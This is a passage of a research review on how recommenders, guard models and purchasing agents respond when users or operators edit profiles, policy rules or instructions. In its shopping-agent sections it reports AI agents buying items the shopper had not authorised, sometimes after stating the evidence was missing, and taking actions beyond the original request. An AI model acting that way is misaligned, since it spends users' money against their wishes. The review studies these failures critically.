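Mamie and van den Bergh's results for edits are hard to reconcile with the original ones. According to figures quoted by Zhou and colleagues, the original edits added two comedies or three and a half horror films to the top ten. The original test averaged over 200 users and labelled items with words from reviews, while Mamie and van den Bergh edited a single invented profile and inferred genres from descriptions. One profile is weak evidence about edits in general, but their explanation also rests on the ranking test, which used 200 real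 users.

### Recommenders that learn to rank

TEARS learns from the whole catalogue. GPT-4 Turbo summarises a user's ratings in about 170 words, and a text encoder converts the summary into a vector. A conventional recommender makes another vector from the ratings themselves, and the system mixes the two:

*z* = α*z*(text) + (1 − α)*z*(history).

A decoder then divides the total probability among the films. Training rewards it for giving more to films the user liked, which leaves less for the others. Unlike in UPR, training therefore penalizes the decoder for giving probability to films the user never watched.

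Penaloza and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo swap each user's favourite and least favourite genres in the summary, then measured how prominent each genre was in the top 20 on a scale from 0 to 1. They had trained one version of the system both to rank items and to keep the text and history vectors close together. When this version made recommendations from the text alone (α = 1), the new favourite's score changed by 0.74 and the old favourite's by 0.47. Without the training to keep the vectors close, the changes were 0.41 and 0.26, so the text's effect came partly from that training and not only from learning to rank.

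Smaller edits worked too. The researchers picked a film ranked between 100th and 500th and replaced one sentence of the summary with a few words about the film's themes. The film typically rose by tens of places. This is a good sign, but the test doesn't show whether films with unrelated themes kept their ranks.

The mixing weight α creates a conflict between accuracy and user control. At α = 0 an edit has no effect, and its effect grows as α rises, but recommendations for unedited profiles were generally most accurate at an intermediate value. A company that chose α for accuracy alone would still be using the user's old ratings, which would weaken the effect of any edit that contradicts them.

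Better profiles don't guarantee better responses to edits. *End-to-end Training for Recommendation with Language-based User Profiles* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2024) presents LangPTune, which trains both the model that writes profiles and the one that ranks items. The writer receives a reward when its profile leads to a better ranking and a penalty for moving too far from its earlier writing. The penalty discourages profiles written in a code that only the two models can use. The ranker learns to place the film a user watched next above other films. With Llama 3 8B as the writer, training raised a standard ranking score on film data from 0.023 to 0.049.

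People who read the trained profiles correctly guessed which of two films the user watched next 58.9% of the time, against 54.7% with untrained profiles. The difference was not statistically significant, but the profiles hadn't become harder to understand. Gao and colleagues left user edits for future work. Their ranker learned only from model-written profiles, so it might respond less well to a sentence in a user's own style.

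More recent systems are designed to take edits or requests. *CTRL-Rec* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2025) uses Llama 3.1 70B to judge how well films fit written requests, and trains embedding models on 220,000 of these judgments. The embedding models learn to predict the judgments instead of general similarity, so a request for no war films can in principle get a vector that points away from war films. The system adds the predicted judgment to its usual score, with a weight that controls how much the request counts.

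Carroll and colleagues studied 19 users of the film site Letterboxd, who rated how well they could control their recommendations at 5.4 out of 7 with written requests and filters, against 4.4 with filters alone. The researchers also had a language model try to turn one user's recommendations into another's. Written requests closed roughly 30% to 45% of the gap that remained after using filters. The model could make several attempts and the researchers kept the best, so this result shows how far a persistent user could get rather than the effect of a single edit.

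In *Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations*, Öncel, Jeong and colleagues (2026) describe a recommender that writes profiles from film trailers, product photos or music. To test it, they have a language model add one concept to a profile or remove every reference to one. They report that these edits steer the recommendations, and that the system recommends more accurately than TEARS.

Removing a concept avoids the trouble with negation, but deleting "war films" is a weaker request than asking to avoid them. Öncel and colleagues also train the text encoder to predict catalogue tags, such as genres and colours, and take the concepts for their edits from the same tags. This training probably helps with edits about those tags, but it is unclear how the system would handle something they don't cover, like the death of a dog.

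### Getting the right items onto the list

A service with billions of items can't score them all, so it first retrieves a limited number of candidates and then ranks those. If an edit affects only the ranking, the service can't recommend a painting video unless one is already among the candidates. *SteerEval* avoids this problem by making sure half the films match the topic.

*CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta shows Instagram and Facebook users a list of interests, in short phrases, that a language model has inferred from their activity. Users can add or remove entries, and their changes take priority over anything the model infers later. When someone adds "Painting", the system searches for matching videos, boosts them in the ranking and can reserve places for them near the top.

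On average, users who went on to watch more than ten videos received a matching video later the same day for 79.6% of the interests they had just added. Some of those videos would have appeared anyway, so Guo and colleagues measured what the system added by randomly assigning users to versions with more and more of its parts switched off.

| Part switched off, in order | Drop in interests served the same day |
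|---|---|
| Ranking boosts for added interests | 8.7 points |
| Reserved places near the top | 11.1 points |
| Search for matching candidates | 13.7 points |

Together, the parts accounted for 33.5 points. Switching them off in another order might have divided the total differently, but finding candidates clearly matters, and an experiment that only reorders a fixed list would not measure its effect.

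Users liked 11.55% of the videos that matched an interest they had added and 9.90% of their other recommendations. But they skipped slightly more of the matching videos within three seconds and spent 10% less time on each. In separate checks, a language model judged 87.2% of the matching videos to be on topic, so the skips don't necessarily mean that the system misread the edit. People may ask for things that they don't end up watching.

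Removing an interest requires a different mechanism, because the ordinary recommender may keep suggesting similar videos. Meta already filtered out content that matched a removed interest. When it also ranked similar videos lower in ordinary recommendations, removed interests became 11.8% less likely to reappear on the same day. That figure is a comparison between two versions of the system, so it doesn't show how much reality TV people still see after asking not to.

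## Changing, deleting and reordering the rules in a written policy

Many organisations use a language model to check whether a message or an agent's action breaks any of a list of written rules. Researchers call this a guard model. It usually answers "safe" or "unsafe", where "unsafe" means only that the message or action breaks a listed rule. Its verdicts are easier to test than recommendations or hotel bookings, because the edited rules usually determine the correct verdict.

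Suppose the travel company's customer service agent promises a client a refund of €300, and the company has three rules:

1. Never show one client's itinerary to another.
2. Never promise a refund above €200.
3. Never give medical advice.

| Edit to the policy | Correct verdict on the promise |
|---|---|
| None | Unsafe |
| Delete rule 2 | Safe |
| Delete rule 3 | Unsafe |
| Reverse the order of the rules | Unsafe |
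| Raise the limit in rule 2 to €400 | Safe |
| Exempt cancelled flights from rule 2 | Safe only if the client's flight was cancelled |

The correct verdict is "unsafe" if the content breaks at least one rule. Deleting every rule it breaks should therefore change the verdict to "safe". Deleting only rules it doesn't break, or reordering the rules, shouldn't change the verdict.

This reasoning fails if one rule grants an exception to another, or if earlier rules take priority over later ones. The labels also have to be complete. If the agent had also revealed someone's itinerary and the annotator had missed it, a correct model would still answer "unsafe" after rule 2 was deleted, and the test would count that as an error. In the benchmark *SafePyramid* (2026), cases break about six rules on average, so deleting one broken rule shouldn't change the verdict. It should only shorten the list of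 broken rules, which the model also has to give.

### Deleting the broken rule

In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) ran the deletion test on Qwen3-4B, a general model with 4 billion parameters, and on DynaGuard-8B, a model trained to judge conversations against rules the user supplies. The examples came from DynaBench, DynaGuard's companion benchmark, whose policies have 13.8 rules on average and 91 at most.

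Deleting only the rules that had been violated changed Qwen3-4B's verdict to "safe" in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned in writing first. DynaGuard-8B's verdict changed in only 36%. At that rate, it would still flag the €300 refund about two times in three after the company had dropped its only rule about refunds.

The rates seem to cover only the violations that each model caught, and Qwen3-4B caught few. Judging from its overall scores, it correctly flagged about 37 of DynaBench's 543 examples, compared with about 100 for DynaGuard-8B. Even with so few cases, the gap between 64% and 36% is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the two models flagged different examples, and Qwen3-4B may have flagged only the most obvious violations.

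Li and colleagues conclude that the models respond to the content being judged and to the position of the rules, rather than to what the rules say. But when they removed the whole policy, the models answered "safe" to nearly everything, so alarming content alone wasn't enough to get it flagged. An empty policy may be an easy special case, though. When a dozen other rules remain in the prompt, a model could be matching the content to a rule on a similar topic, or answering as if one of the rules applies.

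They also argue that specialised training eroded DynaGuard's ability to reason about policies. Showing that would require testing the same model before and after the training, but they compared DynaGuard with Qwen3-4B, which is half its size. They were presenting a competing guard model themselves. None of the models they tested for this had more than 8 billion parameters.

Some operators would be glad if a guard kept flagging dangerous content after someone deleted a rule by mistake. But a company with unusual rules needs a guard that permits what its policy permits.

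### Reordering the rules

Reordering the rules is an invariance test, like paraphrasing a persona, but it doesn't change the wording of any rule. Li and colleagues ran this test on a different benchmark, GuardSet-X. The last column of the table shows how often a model gave an example the same verdict regardless of the order of the rules.

| Model | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, reordered | Consistent verdicts |
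|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 75.6% | 72.8% | 79.6% |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 77.3% | 77.7% | 89.1% |
| GuardReasoner-3B | 60.7% | 67.1% | 65.7% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 81.7% | 74.2% | 86.7% |

DynaGuard-8B had the largest drop in accuracy, 7.4 points. Accuracy barely changed for Qwen3-4B with reasoning, and rose by more than six points for GuardReasoner-3B. The consistency figures are more worrying, because every model changed some of its verdicts. Qwen3-4B with reasoning changed its verdict on about 11% of examples, but the new errors and the new correct answers roughly cancelled out.

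The standard deviations of these consistency scores, from 31 to 47 points, give no information beyond the averages, although Li and colleagues cite their large size as a sign that verdicts flip arbitrarily. Each example is either consistent or not, and a yes-or-no measure with average *p* always has a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)). For Qwen3-4B, that is √(0.796 × 0.204), or 40 points, which matches the reported figure.

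### What shuffled training lists can teach

The competing model, LPG-4B, reasons in ten internal vectors instead of written text, which makes it about 11 times faster than Qwen3-4B with reasoning. Li and colleagues gave each training example a newly sampled and shuffled list of rules to stop the model from relying on their order.

They then tested LPG-4B on a modified DynaBench, in which they shuffled half the rule lists and deleted the broken rules from 30% of the violating examples. Its accuracy fell only from 73.9% to 72.2%, while that of DynaGuard's 4-billion-parameter version fell from 71.8% to 59.5%. However, accuracy on such a mixture is a poor measure of whether a model follows the edits. Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 56.9% to 63.1%, presumably because it answered "safe" to most examples and the deletions made that answer correct more often.

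*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026), an independent audit, ran the deletion test on LPG-4B itself, using 182 cases that the model had flagged.

| Edit | Result for LPG-4B |
|---|---|
| Reorder the rules | Verdict stayed the same in 92.5% of cases |
| Add irrelevant rules | Verdict wrongly became "safe" in 2.7% |
| Delete the broken rule | Verdict became "safe" in 44.5% |
| Replace the broken rule with one that permits the behaviour | Verdict became "safe" in 7.1% |

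LPG-4B therefore does well on most edits that shouldn't change the verdict but badly on edits that should. The worst result, in the last row, would be like replacing rule 2 in the refund example with "agents may promise refunds of any size" and having the guard still object. The model also correctly cited the broken rule's position 91% to 95% of the time when that rule was present, so a correct citation is weak evidence that a guard has understood the rule it cites.

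LPG-4B's training may explain this. The list of rules for an unsafe example always included the rule it broke, so the model could often predict the label from the content alone. Also, many of the rules were prohibitions, such as "Do not give instructions for" obtaining illegal drugs. A model trained on such lists could learn to treat content on a rule's topic as a violation without checking whether the rule forbids or allows it.

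### Training on edited policies

An obvious remedy is to show a model the same content under policies that require different verdicts, so that the content alone can't predict the correct verdict.

*SingGuard* (2026), from Ant Group's AI security lab, describes a guard model for text and images trained partly on such data. Its developers edited existing rules in several ways:

- widening or narrowing what a rule covers
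- adding an exemption
- changing what evidence or intent a rule requires
- changing which rule takes priority

The researchers also wrote new rules, merged or reworded old ones, and showed the model only part of the policy. After each edit, they worked out the label again under the new text. Most of these rules need interpretation, so other language models proposed them and checked the labels, some of which are probably wrong.

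The test had 2,000 examples, 500 for each of four kinds of change. Each kind is named for how the correct verdict under the policy in the prompt compares with the verdict under SingGuard's standard policy. The table compares SingGuard, when it reasons in writing, with the general model Qwen3-VL-8B.

| Correct verdict | Qwen3-VL-8B | SingGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Stays unsafe | 52.4% | 75.8% |
| Stays safe | 94.4% | 91.6% |
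| Changes from unsafe to safe | 73.8% | 72.2% |
| Changes from safe to unsafe | 38.0% | 57.0% |
| Average | 64.7% | 74.2% |

All of the improvement came from cases where "unsafe" was correct. SingGuard did slightly worse where "safe" was correct, including the cases most like the deletion test, where the standard policy forbids the content but no rule in the prompt does. It therefore got better at enforcing new prohibitions but not at disregarding ones that had been removed. A greater tendency to answer "unsafe" can explain only part of the improvement, because the share of violations SingGuard caught rose by 21 points while its false alarms rose by only two.

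The tested rules went beyond the standard policy, but the same team wrote them by a method much like the one it used for the training data. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of the edited policies, because SingGuard's training included about 3 million examples of many kinds.

### AdaGuard and unfamiliar policies

Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *AdaGuard*, applied the same idea to records of what agents did, such as sending a document or modifying a file. They kept each record fixed and changed the policy's permissions, conditions, thresholds or exceptions. For the refund rule, these edits might allow refunds of any size, require a manager's approval, raise the limit to €400, or exempt cancelled flights. They also kept the policy fixed and changed whether the agent had authorisation, whether it refused, or whether its action succeeded. To discourage shortcuts, they varied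 the order, labels and number of the rules, up to 100 per policy.

The resulting data set, AdaptiveSafety, has 10,939 training examples and 1,000 test examples. DynaBench is the better test of unfamiliar policies because its rules come from a different collection.

| Model | Accuracy on AdaptiveSafety | Accuracy on DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| AdaGuard-8B | 89.5% | 76.8% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (before AdaGuard's training) | 58.9% | 51.9% |
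| DynaGuard-8B | 64.1% | 80.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.1% | 83.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 72.1% | 80.9% |
| Jev | 82.4% | 83.6% |

AdaGuard-8B and DynaGuard-8B each beat the other on the data set most like their own training data, so much of AdaGuard's large lead on AdaptiveSafety probably comes from familiarity with that kind of data. AdaGuard's 25-point gain over its starting model on DynaBench is more encouraging, but the starting model judges content by a fixed set of safety categories and caught only 2% of DynaBench's violations. The gain shows that AdaGuard learned to use the rules in the prompt. Ordinary training on many different policies, without any edited pairs, might have taught it the same thing, and the paper has no experiment comparing the two kinds of training.

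These scores also treat each example separately. If every example belongs to a pair and a model gets a share *a* of the examples right, the share of pairs it gets entirely right could be anywhere from 2*a* − 1 to *a*. For AdaGuard-8B, that is 79% to 89.5%. Scoring by pair is more informative, because a model that gives the same answer before and after the edit can't get both examples right when the edit changes the correct answer.

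*Can a Cacheable Decision Model Follow Rules?* (2026) scored pairs this way. The two cases in each pair differed in one condition, such as whether an amount crossed a threshold. After training on similar pairs, the model answered both cases correctly in 98.7% of 150 pairs, up from 30%. However, the facts changed while the rule stayed the same, so the model could have succeeded by learning how such cases usually turn out. The researchers therefore don't claim that it follows rules. They call changing only the rule the decisive test, but had not yet run it.

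The evidence on the effect of shuffling is better. *RePolicy* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a guard that first picks a relevant policy from a library and then applies it. During training, the policies were shuffled and relabelled, and decoys were added. Without these changes, the average F1 score, which rewards catching violations without raising false alarms, fell from 88.2 to 87.5. The benefit might be larger on a test that reorders the policies.

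### A retention limit of 90 days, then 30

A guard's outputs can respond differently to the same edit. In *Jev-Guard*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) built a 2-billion-parameter guard that classifies an action as compliant or a violation, and separately as safe or unsafe. They changed its rules without retraining it.

One rule allowed an agent to keep public analytics data for up to 90 days. The researchers cut the limit to 30 days and tested requests to keep the data for 90 days, which the edit should forbid, and for 14 days, which both versions allow.

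| Limit in the rule | Requested period | Allowed? | Compliance output | Safety output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 90 days | Yes | Compliant | Safe |
| 30 days | 90 days | No | Compliant | Unsafe |
| 90 days | 14 days | Yes | Compliant | Unsafe |
| 30 days | 14 days | Yes | Compliant | Unsafe |

The results were the same for all six versions of each request. The compliance output did not change when the rule was edited. The safety output seems to follow the edit in the first two rows, but it also rejected 14 days under a 90-day limit, so the model can't have been comparing the numbers properly. The safety output was "safe" only when the request and the rule contained the same number, so the model may have been matching the numbers as text. A request for 60 days under the 90-day limit would help test this.

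Across five kinds of rule, the safety output was right on all 30 actions that the edits should have affected, but on only 24 of the 30 that they should have left unchanged. The compliance output was right on all 30 of the unaffected actions, and on 21 of the affected ones both before and after the edit. The compliance output's 21 correct cases included every case about email recipients, publication and storage regions, but only half of those about authorisation for security work. These figures are rough because each rule had only six affected actions.

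Hu and colleagues also edited the categories that the guard uses to label actions. Reversing their order cut its accuracy on 24 actions from 95.8% to 75.0%, although the definitions stayed the same. When they split "Credential access" into password files and API tokens, the guard mislabelled all four actions that needed the new categories. For example, it labelled reading a password file as a "Benign workspace action". It labelled the other 20 actions correctly, so its overall accuracy was 83.3%.

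Even a correct response to an edit may have no effect on what the agent does. In Jev-Guard, a separate check decides whether to allow an action based on a default policy instead of the detailed rules. An operator who tightened the retention rule might see the diagnosis change, but the agent could still keep the data for 90 days.

### Larger models

General models have an advantage on unfamiliar policies. GPT-5.2 scored 83.1% on DynaBench, above both specialised 8-billion-parameter guards, though it is much larger. AI companies have since released stronger models. GPT-5.2 did worse on AdaptiveSafety, mainly because it flagged about 42% of the compliant examples, compared with 9% on DynaBench. It may be too strict about agents' actions. The labels may also reflect conventions that AdaGuard learned in training but GPT-5.2 was not given, such as whether a failed attempt counts as a violation.

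OpenAI has released two classifiers, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b and gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, that read a policy supplied with each request. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends them when a developer has too few labelled examples to train a classifier, or cares more about explainable labels than speed. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a test in which the model judges each text under several policies at once and gets credit only if every label is right. The larger model scored 46.3% and GPT-5 scored 43.2%, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*.

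These scores are less bad than they look. If errors were independent, a model that was right 92.6% of the time on each of ten policies would get all ten right only 46.3% of the time. But the scores don't measure whether a label would change if someone deleted or reversed the relevant rule.

The weights of OpenAI's classifiers are public, so the travel company could check this for its own rules. It could collect messages that the classifier flags, delete the rule that each one breaks, and count how many verdicts change to "safe". It should also try replacing each rule with one that permits the behaviour, since that edit exposed the worst failures in LPG-4B. The test messages should include some near each limit, such as refunds of €190 and €210. Rerunning the unedited prompts would show how many verdicts change by chance.

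## Agents that choose and buy for a described person

A booking agent that can charge a client's credit card has to decide which hotel suits her and whether to book it without asking. A description of her tastes helps it choose a hotel but may not help it decide when to ask. For example, knowing that she prefers quiet hotels doesn't settle whether the agent should pay for a non-refundable room while she is asleep.

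### One product and sixteen models

In *Preference Is Not Permission*, Shimizu and colleagues tested the decision to buy separately from the choice of product. The agent received one product, a short history of the shopper's concerns, and the conditions of sale. It then chose how far to go: recommend the product, shortlist it, put it in the cart, check out, or complete the purchase. It could also look for more information, ask the shopper, or stop.

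The fashion cases came from 15 real Amazon customers who had raised the same concern, such as fit, in reviews of at least two purchases. Five hotel cases used concerns from Booking.com reviews, such as quiet rooms. The researchers counted adding an item to the cart, or any later step, as buying. This choice mattered only for Llama 4 Maverick, which often stopped at the cart. When a product's reviews didn't resolve the shopper's concern, Maverick bought it 77% of the time by this definition, but 10% of the time if adding to the cart doesn't count.

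Fifteen people judged the same kinds of case by choosing the furthest step they would allow: no purchase, ask first, or buy automatically. Even when every condition was favourable, 37 of their 63 judgments were against buying automatically. But they were role-playing the shoppers, so they had no money at stake and no questions from an agent to answer. Without those interruptions, asking first may have appealed to them more than it would to someone who gets phone notifications all day. Two of the fifteen had also co-written the study, but removing their judgments did not change the main conclusions.

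### Changing the circumstances

The researchers started from the favourable case and changed the conditions of sale, keeping the product and the request fixed. The table pools results from all sixteen models.

| Circumstances | How often the models bought |
|---|---|
| Price between 12% and 90% of the shopper's stated limit | 91% to 99% |
| Price 20% above the limit | 0.4% |
| Product is a weak match for the shopper's taste | 89% |
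| Sale is final (fashion) | 8% with the most cautious instruction, 83% with the most permissive |
| Reviews conflict on the shopper's concern or don't cover it (fashion) | 0% with the most cautious instruction, 40% with the most permissive |

The first row covers the three most permissive of the five instructions. Under the second most cautious instruction, the models did react to price below the limit. They bought 72% of the time when the price was 12% of the limit and 49% of the time when it was 90% of the limit.

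Nearly every model stayed within the numerical limit, including those that otherwise bought almost anything. A poor match with the shopper's taste reduced purchases much less. Even the most selective models, Gemini 2.5 and 3.1, bought 57% to 77% of the poorly matched products. They never bought when the reviews had no information about the shopper's concern.

People disagreed about the poorly matched products, with 24% of their judgments against buying, 47% for asking first and 29% for buying automatically. The request also named the exact item to order, such as a hoodie in size M, so an agent could reasonably assume the shopper had already decided.

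The purchases on weak evidence are harder to defend. In 60% of them, the model bought even though it had reported that the evidence was missing or conflicting. Similarly, models discussed in an earlier section could identify a preference as irrelevant and still apply it.

With the most permissive instruction, a low-stock warning raised purchases on weak evidence by 12 percentage points on average, and by up to 40 points in one model.

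### Changing the instruction

None of these changes alter the shopper's standing instruction, so they test how an agent applies a fixed text to new facts. Shimizu and colleagues also edited the instruction to test whether the agent's behaviour follows the text.

| Instruction, in brief | Bought in the favourable case |
|---|---|
| Buy only if confident, and ask if there is any doubt | 34% |
| Buy if it clearly fits, and check when unsure | 63% |
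| Complete the purchase of a suitable item | 94% |
| Buy the best match without checking if it looks suitable | 97% |
| Just buy the best match and don't check | 97% |

The order is right. Nearly all of the change came across the first three instructions, and after that there was little room to rise.

Models differed more when the evidence was weak. Under the two cautious instructions, every model held back from buying in almost every such case. Under the most permissive instruction, the Gemini models, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 still held back nearly every time, while GPT-5 mini and GPT-4.1 mini almost always bought.

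Shimizu and colleagues regard the models that held back as better calibrated, but they compared the models' behavior under all five instructions with the same human judgments, made by people who had not seen the instructions. An agent that buys after the person it buys for has told it not to check may be following the edit, even if most people would never write such an instruction. To test faithfulness, the people would need to judge each case again under each instruction.

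The other two tests used the fourth instruction. In one, the researchers wrote 23 paraphrases of it, for a total of 24 versions including the original. In the other, they made eight placebo edits, such as adding "Please" or reordering clauses. Both tests measured how often each model bought on weak evidence.

| Edit to the instruction | How much purchases on weak evidence varied |
|---|---|
| Five levels of autonomy | Variance of 0.056 within a model |
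| 24 versions with the same meaning | Standard deviation of 4 points in the median model and 22 in the most sensitive |
| Eight placebo edits | Variance of 0.015 within a model |

Each rate comes from 30 decisions (15 shoppers with two kinds of weak evidence each), so the median model changed by about one decision between paraphrases. The ranking of the models was also fairly stable. Its typical correlation with the ranking under the original wording was 0.82 (Kendall's τ), so about 11 of the 120 pairs of models swapped places. No paraphrase made any model buy more often when the evidence was weaker.

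In Shimizu and colleagues' study, trivial placebo edits moved behaviour roughly half as much as the five levels from "ask me" to "don't check" did, with standard deviations of about 12 and 24 percentage points. They report a 3.8-fold difference, but that is a ratio of variances, which makes the placebo result look more reassuring than it is. The placebo effect is also larger than the paraphrase effect in the median model, which is odd. A few unstable models could be raising the average, some placebo edits swapped in near-synonyms, and run-to-run variation may account for part of the effect.

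### Giving the agent a card of personal rules

In another experiment, the researchers turned each person's judgments into a short list of rules, such as confirming before buying an item that can't be returned, and added the list to the system prompt. The table shows how often seven of the sixteen models bought an item when the person had not authorised the purchase.

| Model | Without the card | With the card |
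|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42% | 11% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 55% | 30% |
| GPT-5 mini | 74% | 20% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 87% | 43% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 87% | 48% |

With the card, the models bought in an average of 27% of unauthorised cases, down from 62%, and the rate fell in all sixteen models. Some of this was general caution, because they also bought less often when people had authorised the purchase (64% of cases, down from 85%). But the models did become more selective, as the gap between the authorised and unauthorised rates grew from 23 points to 37.

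Some of the remaining unauthorised purchases may be due to gaps in the cards rather than agents misreading them. Each card came from a fixed template that kept only the conditions with the strongest effect on that person's decisions, so it left out much of what the person wanted. An agent could follow the card exactly and still buy something the person would have refused. Comparing each purchase with both the card and the person's judgment would separate the two kinds of error, though some cards would be unclear about purchases such as a bargain that can't be returned.

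### A poor description or a poor reading

Suppose an agent has to predict which of two hotels a client would choose. A careful human reader of her description would pick the wrong one in a share *d* of cases, and the model disagrees with that reader in a share *r*. If the two kinds of error are independent, the model is wrong about the client in a share

*d*(1 − *r*) + *r*(1 − *d*)

of cases, because two errors cancel out when there are only two options. A model that is wrong 29% of the time could be a perfect reader of a poor description (*d* = 0.29, *r* = 0) or a poor reader of a perfect one (*d* = 0, *r* = 0.29). Its accuracy alone can't show which.

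Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, examined how much of the error comes from the description. They had 267 adults in the United States make 13 choices between pairs of lotteries, such as a guaranteed payment or a chance of a larger one. The participants then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them, and could look at their earlier choices as they wrote. They also made 13 new choices themselves. Their bonus could depend on the agent's decisions, so they had a reason to write good instructions. The table shows how often Claude Opus 4.5 predicted the new choices correctly.

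| What Claude received about the person | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| Two choices between easy pairs | 68% |
| The person's own instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

Two choices were enough to match the written instructions if they came from harder pairs, or from pairs designed to reveal departures from the standard theory of rational choice. The three-point advantage of choices over instructions is only about 0.4 of a question per person. But it is substantial in relative terms, because the instructions improved on no information by six points and the choices by nine.

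The main evidence that people's descriptions were at fault comes from replacing them with instructions Claude wrote. This closed most of the gap, though the reader stayed the same. Claude's instructions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for people's, and used the words "expected" and "value" seven times as often.

In a replication, GPT-5.4 was right 74% of the time with Claude's instructions and 71% of the time with instructions it had written itself. This makes it unlikely that Claude's instructions work well only for Claude.

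This still doesn't show that the models interpret people's own instructions correctly. A longer, more technical text may also be easier for a model to apply. Ellis and Huang could check by asking people to predict the choices from the same instructions. If people also predicted about 71% correctly, the problem would be the instructions. If they did much better, the problem would be how the models interpret them.

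Some of the error may be unavoidable. A standard economic model fitted to the 13 choices was right 75% of the time, which was not significantly better than Claude. Each additional time a participant departed from the standard theory, accuracy fell by 4.1 points for predictions based on instructions and 2.6 points for those based on choices. Ellis and Huang suggest that the preferences of participants who depart more often have more aspects, which are hard to put into words.

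Edit tests therefore have to judge an agent's choices against the written description. An agent can faithfully follow a poor description, as with the client who asks for quiet but enjoys the room above the bar. Claude was also right 65% of the time with no description, so a correct choice doesn't by itself show that an agent followed one.

People's past behaviour can also weaken the effect of an edit. Ellis and Huang gave the agent both a person's instructions and their past choices. When the two led to different predictions, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49%. If the same holds for hotels, a client who edits her profile may see little change when the agent also reads her old bookings. The choices were the better guide on average, so relying on the bookings isn't always a mistake.

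The agent based on a person's choices was more accurate for 46% of participants, and the agent based on their instructions was more accurate for 28%. Participants couldn't tell which worked better for them. Excluding ties, 56% delegated to the more accurate agent, which is not significantly better than guessing. *Agentic Interactions* also reports large differences between people in "machine fluency", its term for the ability to instruct an agent to pursue one's own goals.

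The human judgments that Shimizu and colleagues collected support the same conclusion. A simple statistical model trained on a person's own judgments predicted with 82% accuracy whether that person would allow an automatic purchase. The best single combination of language model and instruction reached 72%, and always predicting the person's most common answer reached 68%. The five instructions weren't written for individual participants, so this comparison doesn't show how well participants could have described their own limits.

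A description can also leave the decision with the person who wrote it. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people without professional software backgrounds. Some wrote rules that allowed an agent to take certain kinds of action, required it to ask first, or forbade the action. Of their 140 rules, 114 required the agent to ask. The agents in this group took 148 actions that went beyond the original request, 133 of them after a user approved. In those 133 cases the agent had asked as instructed, so an agent that understood the rules better would not have prevented them.

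### Spending levels that a profile implies

A client's profile often suggests how much she would spend without giving a figure. *When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026) tested whether agents pick this up by having a buyer agent talk to a seller agent about wireless headphones priced from $50 to $400. In one condition, the buyer had a profile of its client, such as a graduate student for whom every dollar matters or an audiophile for whom price is secondary. The researchers had set a target for the most each person would pay. In the other condition, the buyer had only a maximum budget, which it had to keep secret.

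Another agent read each conversation and estimated the most the buyer would pay. Each cell in the table is the average estimate from about 60 conversations. The table also includes results for a version of the profiles with no words about money.

| Target or budget | Full profile | Profile without money words | Secret budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $88 | $142 | $111 |
| $100 | $104 | $130 | $155 |
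| $150 | $163 | $171 | $185 |
| $200 | $260 | $215 | $185 |
| $300 | $377 | $236 | $211 |
| $500 | $510 | $520 | $222 |
| Rise in estimate per extra dollar | $1.00 | $0.85 | $0.21 |

With full profiles, the estimates rose one for one with the targets, though they were off by $48 on average. Most of this relationship remained when the profiles left out words like "budget" and "afford", so the agents weren't just repeating those words. The worst case was the graduate student, whose estimate rose from $88 to $142, possibly because her new profile mentions shared housing and the bus but no longer gives any direct sign that she is short of money.

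Rewording the prompt around the profile made almost no difference (slopes of 0.99 and 1.00), but changing the person described did. Three profiles aimed at $300 led to estimates of $290 for an investment analyst, $386 for a music enthusiast and $480 for an audio engineer. None of these estimates is clearly wrong, because nobody knows what such people would pay.

The experiment doesn't measure spending. Claude Haiku 4.5 played the buyer, the seller and the estimator, so the estimator probably shared the buyer's assumptions about students and audiophiles. Alavi and Nozari removed personal details from the conversations and still got a slope of 0.93, but some of their edited examples include phrases such as "reasonably priced". The estimates also depended on the prices quoted in the conversation. Removing those prices didn't change the order of the six profiles, but it raised the estimate for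 the audiophile to $1,390.

The buyers had to hide their secret budgets, so the low slope partly shows that they succeeded and isn't evidence that agents ignore budgets. A budget is also a maximum rather than a target, and a shopper with $500 can sensibly buy headphones for $150. Alavi and Nozari were mainly interested in privacy, and their result shows a risk for clients, since an agent that follows a client's profile closely can reveal to a seller roughly what the client would pay.

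Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, measured actual choices. Models picked between two hotel rooms for a user in 240 cases, with differences in price, view, floor and other features. The researchers estimated how much each feature and the price affected the choice. If β is the size of an effect, then

willingness to pay for a feature = −β(feature) / β(price).

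For example, if a harbour view adds 0.6 to a room's score and every extra HK$100 takes away 0.2, the view is worth HK$300.

Describing the user as a business traveller whose company pays for everything, or showing the model expensive past choices, raised these values. Describing a student who travels as cheaply as possible, or showing cheap past choices, lowered them. Both changes are in the right direction, but the descriptions are extreme, so the test gives little evidence of how models would respond to a description of someone who is slightly careful with money. The main results come from GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Reusens and colleagues left out several smaller models because they often chose the first room regardless of its features, or seemed to prefer higher prices.

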